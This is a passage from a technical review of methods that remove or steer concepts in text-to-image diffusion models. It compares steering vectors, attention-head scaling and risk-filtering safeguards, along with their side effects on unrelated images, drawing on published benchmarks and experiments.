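The reverse test, which reset what text tokens read from the image, preserved at least 84.4% of every improvement. Most of the effect therefore depends on the image-to-text part of joint attention, although a tenth to a quarter of the improvement remained without it. That part is a sensible place to intervene, but the test covers only two rewards in one model, and neither involves removing a concept.

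The same study explains how joint attention can turn a constant vector into different changes in different regions. Suppose a region gives 20% of its attention to text and 80% to other image regions, and the vector shifts all the text keys so that their logits rise by ln 2. The odds of attending to text double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises text's share of attention to 33%. That share may change by more or less in a region with a different query.

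In separate cross-attention, where regions attend only to text, the same shift in the logits cancels out. Shifting all the value vectors equally adds the same vector to every region, much like the constant subtraction that failed to remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This difference may explain why constant vectors work much better in joint attention.

### Directions compared with heads

Steering vectors have a clear advantage when the prompt describes a concept indirectly. The AHV safeguard can detect ambiguous words such as "skin", but it has to identify the individual tokens responsible. CASteer uses the combined effect of the whole prompt at each region, regardless of which tokens contributed. It can't directly remove content that arises in self-attention, however, and when Gaintseva and colleagues tried steering parts of the network outside cross-attention, the images became badly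 degraded.

A concept direction may contain more than the intended concept. Zhang and colleagues object to methods that correct internal image representations because those representations mix risky and safe elements that are hard to separate. When Gaintseva and colleagues generated images from CASteer's steering vectors alone, the vector for "hat" produced only women in hats, and the one for "Snoopy" produced a boy with Snoopy. They had built the hat vector from prompt pairs such as "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", but subtracting the second prompt had not removed the girl.

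Related concepts can also share almost the same direction. In FLUX.1-schnell, Konovalova and colleagues compared six kinds of inappropriate content and found cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.96 between their vectors. Steering against one kind would therefore suppress much of the others. This is useful for a general safety filter but a problem for a user who wants to block nudity and allow violence.

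CASteer, like scaling a word, acts more strongly in some regions than in others. SHIFT steers text tokens that the whole image attends to, so it has no measure of what each region contains. When SHIFT suppressed small objects (glasses, hats and smiles) strongly enough to remove them from about half the images, the area outside the object had a DINOv2 similarity of only 0.54 to the original.

CASteer steers the output of the whole cross-attention layer rather than selected heads. Gaintseva and colleagues also tried steering each head's output separately, and Snoopy's CLIP score was 48.9, almost the same as the 48.7 from steering the whole layer. Because this test still changed every head, it doesn't show whether steering only the relevant ones would preserve more of the image.

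Their tests on layers suggest that steering only some of them could help. Steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers of SDXL removed van Gogh's style completely, according to a GPT-4o classifier, and changed other artists' images less (LPIPS of 0.12 instead of 0.19). The same restriction made removing Snoopy less effective, with a CLIP score of 57.2 instead of 48.7, apparently because characters enter in earlier layers than style does.

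Either approach takes little preparation. On SDXL, CASteer needs 7 minutes on one GPU for a concept with 50 prompt pairs and 28 minutes for one with 210. These times are short because it can take its vectors from a one-step version of the model. SHIFT takes 8 to 16 minutes per concept and stores 243 MB, mostly for the classifiers. The AHV safeguard takes longer to set up but then needs only a few prompts for each new risk. Steering also needs suitable prompt pairs, which someone has to write. If they are chosen carelessly, the vector for a hat can also encode a girl.

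Gaintseva and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for acting on the cross-attention output. They approximate its dependence on the text vectors as linear:

h ≈ h₀ + G · (e − e₀)

where e holds the text vectors, h holds all the cross-attention outputs, and the matrix G describes how small changes in one affect the other. Any change that someone can make to h by editing the text, they can also make directly. The reverse is true only if G can reach every possible output, which is unlikely because there are far more outputs than text values. With one text value and G = (1, 2), for example, editing the text can produce changes such as (1, 2) or (2, 4) but never (1, 0).

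The best direct change to the outputs is therefore at least as good as the best change to the text vectors, for the same maximum size of change. But the linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a reflection can be large. The theorem compares steering only with editing text vectors. Scaling heads also changes the layer's output, so by the same reasoning direct steering would be at least as flexible as scaling heads, almost by definition.

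Flexibility helps only if the method finds the right change, and CASteer searches only along an averaged difference. Meral and colleagues found that constant vectors built by averaging the differences between the original and retrained image models recovered only 12% to 79% of the improvement. Vectors fitted to match the retrained model's predictions recovered at least 90% in every case.

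## Damage to the rest of the image

Steering image generation away from Snoopy also changed pictures of legislators. Scaling attention heads has side effects too, partly because a head that responds to one concept often responds to others.

### Heads that serve several concepts

Weakening the heads for physical and chemical processes in SDXL also damaged the plastic look of the melting car. Park and colleagues describe this look as entangled with the melting, though the plastic took longer to disappear than the melting did.

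Some overlap between concepts is built into HRVs. If 40,000 of a head's 105,000 points go to material and 30,000 go to image style, the head will probably rank high for both, and weakening it to remove copper will also weaken the style.

The heads ranked lowest for a concept also matter to the image, because their points went to other concepts. Weakening them first removed unrelated content from some images but left the target concept.

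Scaling only one word limits this damage. If the factor applies only to "copper", the head still passes on information from "bowl" as before. But the factor scales everything the head takes from "copper", which may include colour and shine as well as material.

### Factors that grow too large

Concept adjusting spread a tint across SDXL's pictures of "A rose-colored vase", and Park and colleagues suspect that their normalisation caused it. They scale each HRV to sum to the number of heads (1,300 in SDXL and 128 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so a few entries may become very large.

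The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, because the average entry is 1 in both models. An entry equals the concept's share of the points at one head, divided by its average share over all heads. If colour gets 3% of the points on average and 60% at one head, that head's entry is 20 in either model. Some heads in SDXL would have to stand out more from the average, which is plausible with ten times as many heads, but Park and colleagues don't report how large the entries are.

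A large entry could spread a colour beyond the intended object. Concept adjusting doubles the desired entry, so a head with entries of 20 for colour and 0 for plants multiplies its attention to "rose" by 40. Suppose the word's original weight in that head was 0.30 at the vase and 0.01 at the wall behind it. The adjustment raises the wall's weight to 0.40, more than the vase's original weight.

Park and colleagues propose capping every HRV entry at some limit b. At b = 4, the factor in this example would fall from 40 to 8 and the wall's weight to 0.08. They left testing the cap to future work. A cap that is too low could bring the flowers back, because it would also weaken the heads that best separate the colour from the plant.

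### The price of stronger suppression

In the AHV safeguard for FLUX, the strength α determines how far a token's logits fall for a given risk score. The table shows how much of a small attention weight survives for two invented scores:

| Strength | Harmless word, score 0.02 | Explicit word, score 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 30 | 55% | 0.06% |
| α = 50 | 37% | 0.0004% |
| α = 300 | 0.25% | practically 0 |

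The explicit word already has almost no influence at α = 30, so raising α further mainly affects words with low scores. Some of these words help convey nudity in an indirectly worded prompt, and others are harmless.

When Zhang and colleagues raised α from 30 to 300, the risk ratio for sexual content fell by more than half, but all three quality measures on harmless prompts got worse, with the CLIP score falling and FID and LPIPS rising.

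At the default of α = 50, the damage to harmless images is small on average. Zhang and colleagues measured it on 1,000 captions from MS COCO, first with protection against nudity only and then with protection against blood, horror, weapons and drugs together. They used FID and LPIPS to compare the images with the unprotected model's.

| Method | Nudity: CLIP | Nudity: FID | Nudity: LPIPS | Four risks: CLIP | Four risks: FID | Four risks: LPIPS |
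|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30.96 | – | – | 30.96 | – | – |
| AHV safeguard | 30.84 | 22.16 | 0.07 | 30.46 | 28.56 | 0.12 |
| UCE | 31.07 | 21.90 | 0.28 | 30.92 | 25.47 | 0.10 |
| EraseAnything | 30.97 | 23.30 | 0.28 | 30.94 | 30.42 | 0.14 |
| CASG | 31.00 | 26.60 | 0.11 | 30.95 | 26.26 | 0.10 |

Suppressing four risks lowered the CLIP score by 0.50, about four times as much as suppressing nudity. This is unsurprising, because a harmless word is more likely to resemble at least one risk vector when there are more of them. In this test, UCE and CASG did less damage than the safeguard on all three measures, but they left at least three quarters of the harmful content in every category.

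The results for the two competing methods, UCE and EraseAnything, are also a little odd. Both changed individual images much less when they removed four risks than when they removed one, with LPIPS falling from 0.28 to 0.10 for UCE and to 0.14 for EraseAnything. The safeguard's large LPIPS advantage in the nudity test may therefore depend on how Zhang and colleagues set up those two methods.

On Qwen-Image, protection against nudity raised the CLIP score slightly, from 31.41 to 31.49. The FID was 22.33 and the LPIPS was 0.09.

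### Prompts about people

Zhang and colleagues say that the loss of prompt match is more likely when a harmless prompt is close to a risky subject, and they give prompts about people as examples. The safe set contains only objects, so the AHV of a word such as "woman" or "shirtless" may resemble the nudity vector more than any safe vector.

An average over 1,000 captions can hide large changes to some of the images. If the safeguard left 80% of the images untouched and changed the rest by an LPIPS of 0.35, the average would be only 0.07. Zhang and colleagues report no separate scores for prompts about people, so the size of the loss on those prompts is unknown. A company that makes fashion or medical images would need that figure more than the overall average.

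The annotators' similarity ratings suggest that the changes were also more common than an LPIPS of 0.07 implies. The ratings averaged 3.52 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.86, so at most about a quarter of the 100 harmless images can have received a perfect 5. Unless the annotators rated identical pictures below 5, the safeguard visibly changed most of the images.

Adding people to the safe set might help, but it would also raise the safe similarity of words such as "skin", which the safeguard needs to catch in indirectly worded prompts.

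### Damage to related concepts

Benchmarks of side effects have mostly tested methods that change a model's weights or add trained parts, rather than methods that scale attention heads. They are still useful here because they test for damage that a general quality score can miss.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with an optional size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". Each attribute had three possible values or could be left out, giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt and used CLIP to check whether each image showed what it should.

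Before removal, the model correctly drew the concepts that were meant to stay in 92% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 53% to 67% of cases, depending on the method, and three other recognition models gave similar results. Accuracy fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. For example, after "blue couch" was removed, none of the methods could produce a blue chair.

Attributes also moved to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues erased one of two objects in a prompt, such as the couch in "a blue couch and a potted plant", and checked whether the other object took on its attribute. This happened in 35% of cases in the original model and in 52% to 61% after erasure. In one example, attention to "wooden" shifted from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

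The AHV safeguard could have the same problem. It suppresses individual words, so it may weaken a noun but not its adjective, which could then attach to something else. Zhang and colleagues did not check for this in their tests on ordinary captions.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, concentrated on lookalikes. After erasing "cat", for example, they tested whether the model could still draw a tiger or a cheetah. Their benchmark covers more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt, in percent:

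| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE preserved similar objects best but removed the least of the target objects. Stronger removal doesn't always damage similar objects more, since Receler removed far more of the target objects than ESD did and preserved similar objects about equally well. Artists' styles were harder to separate, and the two methods that preserved similar artists best were also the two that left most of the target style.

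UCE's accuracy on similar objects fell only slightly in one test, from 85.0% to 82.7%, but Saha and colleagues found a much larger drop on kept concepts, from 92% to 67%. Both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Saha and colleagues' prompts often combine several attributes, which probably makes their test more sensitive to damage. A single benchmark therefore can't establish how precise a method is.

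Amara and colleagues also show how an average can understate the harm. For four of the erased concepts, they used a language model to ask questions about each image. UCE's average score on prompts for other concepts fell only from 77.6 to 74.3. But on prompts for lookalikes, the score for whether the requested object appeared fell from 89.0% to 80.3% with UCE and to 67.1% with MACE.

Even when the right object appeared, it often had misaligned body parts or looked less sharp. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images showing concepts that UCE should have left unchanged. They tended to prefer the unmodified model's images for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

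### Acting less strongly or less often

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment that compared two equally strong shifts to a model's activations, one in a direction chosen to produce cats and one in a random direction. On 40 truck prompts, both shifts damaged the trucks equally, but only the cat shift added cats, in five images. On 40 dog prompts, the cat shift replaced dogs with cats, while the random shift neither removed dogs nor added cats. The cat direction came from contrasting cats with dogs, so it also led away from dogs.

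In the truck images, the size of the shift caused the damage, and its direction caused the unwanted cats. Capping the shift, lowering α, or intervening at fewer steps or in fewer heads reduces its size.

Zhang and colleagues say that suppressing only until the noise scale reaches 400 is enough to remove risky content, but they don't report scores on harmless prompts for other stopping points. Stopping early can't protect the composition, because the layout settles in the first steps, before suppression stops.

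The evidence for choosing heads is better. Relaxing the criterion in the sensitive heads let the AHV safeguard remove more nudity at α = 50 than it otherwise did at α = 300. Harmless images suffer more as α rises, so being able to use a lower value is an advantage.

Ahn and colleagues found that a few heads can spoil the result for a whole layer. In Stable Diffusion 3, they guided an image with every head in a layer, then with only the heads that had scored well individually. Using only those heads made the image look better in two layers that had performed poorly and in two that had performed well. The evidence is a set of images for one prompt.

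They also compared partial and full disruption of the selected heads at several guidance strengths. Partial disruption gave the best result on most measures, so lowering the guidance strength was not an adequate substitute. Both findings concern steering away from a disrupted head rather than scaling attention to a word.

### Sparing what other concepts share

Another approach is to act only on words that resemble the target, and to remove only the part of them that other concepts don't need. The AHV safeguard leaves a token's logits unchanged if its risk score is zero or negative. AdaVD, a method for Stable Diffusion, removes the target's direction from each token's value vector in cross-attention, more strongly the closer that vector is to the target's.

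The target's direction may still include features that other concepts need, such as the cartoon look that Snoopy shares with Mickey Mouse. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, therefore changed the direction. Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of a small set of concepts to keep, stacks M of them as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces the target's value vector t with

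d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ · t

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are large in the kept concepts. Suppose a value vector has two numbers, one for "cartoon" and one for "Snoopy", and t is (1, 1). If the kept concepts vary only in the first number, with an average square of 4, then at γ = 0.5 the new direction is (0.22, 2), which points almost entirely toward Snoopy. With the gate fully open, removing the original direction from another cartoon character at (2, 0) would leave (1, −1), while removing the new one leaves about (1.98, −0.22).

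A larger γ brings the direction back towards t, and a smaller one protects the kept concepts more. These are the results for removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at γ = 0.5:

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP | Mickey, FID | SpongeBob, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 28.51 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 111.90 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| SPM | 23.89 | 33.06 | 34.70 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
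| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 7.42 | 1.95 | 5.32 |

CARE removed slightly more of Snoopy than AdaVD and changed every other subject less. But AdaVD already had most of the advantage over the older methods, so the new direction adds a modest improvement. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AdaVD's gate from the effect of working on value vectors.

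Protecting related concepts can also protect the target. When Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE left Mickey with a CLIP score of 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 for the unmodified model. In Amara and colleagues' weight-editing experiments, adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to keep improved images of those animals but left some distortions, and the erased cat gradually came back. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, didn't prevent the distortions.

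*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) also reports a tension between keeping side effects small and resisting prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

Erasing a concept together with its synonyms, such as "cat" with "kitten", may ease the trade-off. When Amara and colleagues did this, images of related concepts had fewer artefacts than when they erased the concept alone, and the average quality score rose from 71.9% to 78.3%. Erasing unrelated concepts together gave no such benefit, with a score of 71.4%.

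## Why the intervention sometimes misses its concept

Scaling attention can change the rest of a picture while leaving the target concept in place. Park and colleagues looked for such failures across their 34 visual concepts and illustrated them with images from SDXL. Steering failed for some concepts because SDXL couldn't draw them reliably. It failed for facial expressions, which SDXL drew well, because the HRV didn't rank the heads usefully.

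### Concepts without a usable ranking

With a fixed seed, SDXL often failed to distinguish "three" from "four", or "natural light" from "spotlight". If a word has no clear effect on the picture, ordered weakening has nothing to remove, so the test can't show whether the ranking is right. Park and colleagues expect better image models to solve this problem.

The HRV alone doesn't show whether the intervention will miss its concept. Every update gives a point to some concept, and normalisation then scales every vector to the same total. The vector for a concept that the model can't draw therefore looks as usable as the one for animals.

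For facial expressions, weakening the supposedly most relevant heads first did not make the concept disappear any sooner. Park and colleagues suspect that their ten words, which include "happy", "confused" and "crying", were too broad. The way they count points may also have contributed, because it averages attention over the whole picture and an expression fills only a small part of it. If a head gives "smiling" a weight of 0.50 in the 5% of regions that show a face and 0.02 everywhere else, the average is only 0.044, so a word such as "forest" with a weight of 0.06 everywhere would get the point. The list of concepts also includes "facial features" and "people", which probably compete for the same regions. Rebuilding the vectors from close-up portraits would test the effect of averaging, and leaving out the two competing concepts would test the effect of competition.

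The prompt "A single rusted nut" failed differently. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, concept adjusting removed the edible nut but didn't produce a metal one. Scaling changes how much of a word's value vector reaches the image, but it can't add a meaning the vector lacks. If CLIP's vector for "nut" represents mostly food, removing that meaning leaves little else. The choice of heads may also contribute, since the ten words used to compute the HRV for tools include "hammer" and "wrench" but no screws or bolts.

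### Where a problem shows and where an edit helps

HRVs and similar scores identify heads by what they attend to, on the assumption that these are also the heads worth changing. In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (NeurIPS 2026), Wu and Summa tested a related assumption about larger parts of the model, that the best place to correct a problem is where it is easiest to detect.

Each of the 216 pairs of prompts has the same object and setting, but one prompt gives the object a common attribute and the other a rare one. For example, a red pizza becomes a blue pizza, and a black cat becomes a glass cat. Image models often get the rare version wrong.

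The problem was already detectable in the text encoder. Wu and Summa tried to reconstruct the vector for a whole prompt from separate vectors for the attribute, the object and the setting. A score based on the reconstruction error ranked every rare prompt above every common one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and one of Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they had picked the rare prompts for their rarity, and word frequency alone ranks a rare prompt above a common one 79% of the time.

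Small trained adapters reduced the vectors' reconstruction error, but the colours in the images didn't change on any of the seven prompts where they could be scored. On a separate set of six prompts, an adapter made the colours worse and an attention edit inside the U-Net made them slightly better, though that is too few prompts to settle much.

To find where in the U-Net the problem showed up, Wu and Summa took the 20% of image regions that attended most to the object word and measured what share of the attribute word's attention fell within them. If 60% of the attention to "red" falls on the pizza but only 55% of the attention to "blue" does, the difference is 0.05. The largest positive difference was in the deep encoder, the last block of the U-Net's shrinking half. It was 0.028 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.004 in SDXL.

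They then edited one block at a time, throughout all 40 denoising steps, in three ways:

- **Boost** strengthens attention to the attribute word in the object's regions.
- **Zero** removes attention to that word in the same regions.
- **Flatten** gives every token the same weight, so that each region receives a plain average of them all.

The outcome measure is the colour hit rate, the share of the object's pixels close to the requested colour. Only 52 of the 216 rare prompts have a colour that the scoring program recognises, so the measure excludes prompts such as the glass cat. The table shows the average change in the hit rate. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

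| Model and block | Boost | Zero | Flatten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, first encoder block | −0.0002 | +0.0003 | +0.0200* |
| SDXL, deep encoder | −0.0013 | −0.0011 | +0.0054 |
| SDXL, middle | +0.0018 | −0.0003 | −0.0037 |
| SDXL, first decoder block | +0.0061 | −0.0002 | −0.1338* |
| SDXL, second decoder block | +0.0011 | +0.0007 | +0.0008 |
| SD 1.5, first encoder block | −0.0031 | −0.0050* | −0.2199* |
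| SD 1.5, second encoder block | −0.0041 | −0.0010 | −0.1731* |
| SD 1.5, deep encoder | +0.0021 | −0.0029 | +0.0577 |
| SD 1.5, middle | −0.0015 | −0.0022 | +0.0123 |
| SD 1.5, first decoder block | +0.0084 | −0.0031 | +0.0207 |
| SD 1.5, second decoder block | +0.0002 | −0.0018 | −0.0576 |
| SD 1.5, third decoder block | −0.0005 | −0.0031 | +0.0296 |

Boosting in the deep encoder, where the attention difference was clearest, had no detectable effect in either model. The largest gains came from the first decoder block, where the U-Net starts to expand the grid again. Even there, boosting gave the right colour to less than one extra pixel in a hundred.

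### How strong the evidence for the decoder is

To estimate how easily chance could produce such gains, Wu and Summa averaged each prompt's change over five seeds. They then randomly flipped the signs of the 52 changes and averaged them, repeating this 5,000 times. If boosting does nothing, a rise is as likely as an equal fall, so these averages show what to expect from chance. In SDXL's first decoder block, about 1.7% of these averages were at least as far from zero as the real one.

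That probability is below the usual limit of 5%, but SDXL has five blocks, so this is one of five results. Even if none of five independent edits had any effect, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one result would fall below the limit. The correction multiplies the smallest of the five probabilities by five, which gives 8.4%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the decoder result had a probability of 3.8%, the second smallest of seven, so the correction multiplies it by 7/2 and gives 13.4%. Both corrected probabilities are above 5%. The smallest of the seven belonged to the second encoder block, where boosting made the colours slightly worse.

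A direct comparison favors the decoder over the encoder in SDXL, where boosting the first decoder block outperformed boosting the deep encoder by 0.0074 (uncorrected p = 0.003). The difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was similar, at 0.0063, but was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

Boosting may still have an effect even though it did not pass the test. If the true effects were as large as the measured ones, an uncorrected test with 52 prompts would detect them only about 69% of the time in SDXL and 56% in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

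In a further check on 220 other prompts, boosting SDXL's first decoder block moved the background towards the requested colour as much as it moved the object. When a separate segmentation model located the object, the gain over the unmodified picture was no longer clearly different from zero. The boost may therefore tint the whole image slightly instead of colouring the pizza, much as concept adjusting spread a rose tint beyond the vase.

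Flattening had much larger effects, but the blocks that mattered differed between models. In SDXL, flattening the first decoder block lowered the hit rate by 0.134, while in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the large losses came from flattening the first two encoder blocks.

Wu and Summa describe the decoder's advantage as suggestive, not established. They measured only colour, tested two U-Nets and no diffusion transformers, and fixed the strength of the boost in advance. They also edited whole blocks, so all 30 cross-attention layers in SDXL's first decoder block, each with several heads, received the same edit.

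### How this fits with the results for single heads

Head-level scaling has had clearer successes, such as cutting misread words from 63.0% to 15.9%. One likely reason is that concept adjusting can strengthen "lavender" in some heads and subtract it in others, whereas boosting a whole block strengthens the word in every head.

The tasks differ as well. Stable Diffusion can draw a purple vase, and the flowers come from a second meaning of the word, which the method can subtract. "Blue" in "a blue pizza" has no such meaning to subtract, and the difficulty probably comes from the pizza, which is almost always another colour in the training images.

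The number of places edited also matters. Park and colleagues rescale a word in every cross-attention layer, and the test that removed nudity from a FLUX image removed one word from 68 heads, most of them spread over about twenty blocks. When Wu and Summa zeroed the colour word in one block, every other block could still supply it, so their null results for zeroing are unsurprising.

The best evidence for head rankings also concerns removal. Weakening heads in the order given by HRVs worked better than weakening them in random order for all six concepts compared, so attention-based scores did predict which heads to weaken. The block-level study found little evidence that such measurements predict where to strengthen. These findings are compatible because removing a concept only requires disrupting a process that already works, while generating a blue pizza requires the model to do something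 it usually fails at.

Repeating the study with individual heads would help settle the matter. Wu and Summa already calculate their attention measure for each head before averaging over the block. They could boost the heads with the largest differences, then an equal number of random heads from the same block, and compare the hit rates.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports a similar failure in language models. It examines directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. Adding some of these directions weakened the concept in the model's answers. The method adds vectors in a different kind of model, so the result is not direct evidence about image generators.

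### Acting at the wrong stage

An edit in the right heads can still miss its concept if it comes at the wrong time. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries match recognisable objects or styles.

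Separate autoencoders were trained for the early, middle and final stages of generation, and particular entries were then strengthened or removed. In the early stage, this could control the layout, for instance by confining apples to one quarter of the picture. In the middle stage, it changed the style but no longer affected the layout. In the final stage, it changed only fine texture.

Strengthening "cartoon" only at the end would therefore do little, even in heads that respond to style. Ordered weakening avoids this problem because it acts at every step.

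However, good timing doesn't help if the block is badly chosen. In SDXL's deep encoder, the attention difference was largest in the first third of the steps, but boosting the deep encoder during those steps lowered the hit rate by 0.010. Boosting the first decoder block during the same steps raised it by 0.008. Wu and Summa report these as plain averages over 100 prompts, without significance tests.

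### Meaning that travels through the end markers

The intervention may also miss its concept because the colour reaches the image through tokens other than the colour word. In SDXL's first decoder block, removing the colour word changed the hit rate by only 0.0002, while flattening attention to all tokens lowered it by 0.134. Some of that drop may be unrelated to colour, because flattening can distort or move the object while the scored area stays fixed.

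The design of CLIP's text encoder makes this likely. Each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the encoder also doesn't mask the padding, so the padding takes in information from the words. In "A vase in lavender color", information about lavender can't reach the vector for "vase", but it can reach the vectors for "color" and for the roughly 70 end markers that fill the remaining places in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Scaling only "lavender" leaves those later vectors unchanged.

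Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tested this route directly, mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model often draws glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". They set different parts of the text encoder's output to zero and looked at the resulting pictures:

| Vectors set to zero | Glasses in the picture |
|---|---|
| None | yes |
| "glasses" | yes |
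| All end markers | yes |
| "glasses" and all end markers | no |

Either route alone was enough to produce the glasses. The evidence is limited to example images, and zeroing both sets of vectors also changed other things in the picture. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the end markers kept the rose orange at a factor of zero, which would explain why only negative factors worked.

The end markers are also nearly identical. When Li and colleagues replaced the words of a prompt with copies of a single end marker, the model still produced a picture with similar content. Removing a concept from only one or two end markers would therefore have little effect on the picture.

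Their own method cleans all of them together. It stacks the vectors for the unwanted word and the end markers into a matrix, then splits this matrix into independent components. The size of each component is its singular value σ, and the method replaces σ with

σ · e^(−σ)

A value of 5 falls to 0.03, while a value of 0.1 falls only to 0.09. This works because content that the vectors share ends up in the largest components. In one example, deleting the top two components removed the glasses, but deleting the bottom 70 did not. A second step adjusts the text vectors during generation to disrupt attention to the unwanted word and preserve attention to the rest.

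They compared the method with Prompt-to-Prompt's re-weighting, which scales a word equally in every head, and with negative prompting. The latter puts the unwanted word into the pass that normally has an empty prompt, so that guidance steers away from it. The scores come from an object detector, and lower means less of the unwanted object:

| Method | Various objects | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 0.451 | 0.664 |
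| Re-weighting the word | 0.339 | 0.634 |
| Negative prompt | 0.141 | 0.513 |
| Cleaning the text vectors only | 0.367 | – |
| Cleaning and adjusting | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Re-weighting barely affected cars, as one would expect if the end markers also carry "car". But cleaning the vectors alone did slightly worse than re-weighting on the various objects, so most of the method's advantage comes from the second step. The glasses experiment is better evidence for the role of end markers than these scores. The full method takes about half a minute per image.

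*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the end markers a smaller role. It found that the words carry most of the information about content, while the padding mainly affects style. This is compatible with the glasses experiment, in which the word alone was sufficient. If the padding does carry mostly style, "watercolour" should be harder than "dog" to remove by scaling its own token, which would be easy to test.

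How much meaning the padding carries depends on the model. SDXL doesn't use its padding, whereas joint attention writes information there in FLUX and, according to *Padding Tone*, in Stable Diffusion 3. Further training for image generation can also teach a text encoder to store meaning in the padding. But in the FLUX example with "nude", zeroing attention to the word in 68 heads was enough to remove the concept, so the padding evidently didn't supply it.

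Weakening the end markers along with the word "copper" to remove the copper would weaken the bowl too, because those markers summarise the whole prompt.

### Whether a few units can hold a concept

A concept may also depend on so many parts of a network that no short list of heads controls it. Researchers have studied this most closely for memorised images, which are training pictures that a model reproduces when given the right caption.

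Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, traced such pictures to individual neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Here a neuron is one entry in the value vectors of a cross-attention layer. For each of 500 captions linked to memorised images, they searched as follows:

1. Find the neurons whose activity on this caption is far outside their normal range, and switch them off.
2. If different seeds still lead to suspiciously similar first denoising steps, lower the bar and switch off more.
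3. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and drop any that turn out not to matter.

The median list had 4 neurons for pictures that the model copied exactly, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. For pictures where the model copied only the general template, the median was 21, and about a third of these captions involved at least 50. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

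Setting these neurons to zero was enough, and negative factors worked no better. The result for the orange rose was different, possibly because of the end markers. Switching off a value neuron removes its contribution from every token, including the end markers, whereas zeroing attention to the words leaves the end markers' contribution in place.

Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that a few neurons are often responsible for memorising an image, but noted that other parts of the network draw it. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Finding Dori*, a study that Hintersdorf and Struppek helped to lead. They found that removing the neurons blocks the path from the original caption but leaves the picture in the model. After pruning, the original captions still brought back 20% of the exactly copied images, but other inputs brought back 99%. For a second pruning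 method, the figures were 0% and 72%. The same test almost never produced images that the model hadn't memorised, so it wasn't simply forcing arbitrary pictures out of the network.

Two other findings support the same conclusion. Different inputs that led to the same picture produced different activations, and different pruning methods selected different weights for the same picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues got more reliable removal by fine-tuning the trained model, without retraining it from scratch, than by pruning selected weights.

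The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The short lists correctly identify the neurons through which a particular caption triggers a picture, but not every place the model stores that picture. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only model with a large public set of known memorised captions, so neither shows whether newer models behave the same way.

Removing a memorised image also differs from removing a concept. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that a model should still be able to draw cars after losing one photograph of a car, but not after losing the concept. A concept can appear in many pictures and follow from many prompts, so it probably has more routes through the network than a single image does.

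The same distinction may apply to attention heads. Weakening 11 heads removed the copper from "a bowl made of copper", but every prompt in the test for materials named the material. It is unknown whether weakening those heads would also remove the copper from "an old penny", where the model has to infer the material. Running ordered weakening on prompts like that would show whether the heads control a material even when the prompt doesn't name it.
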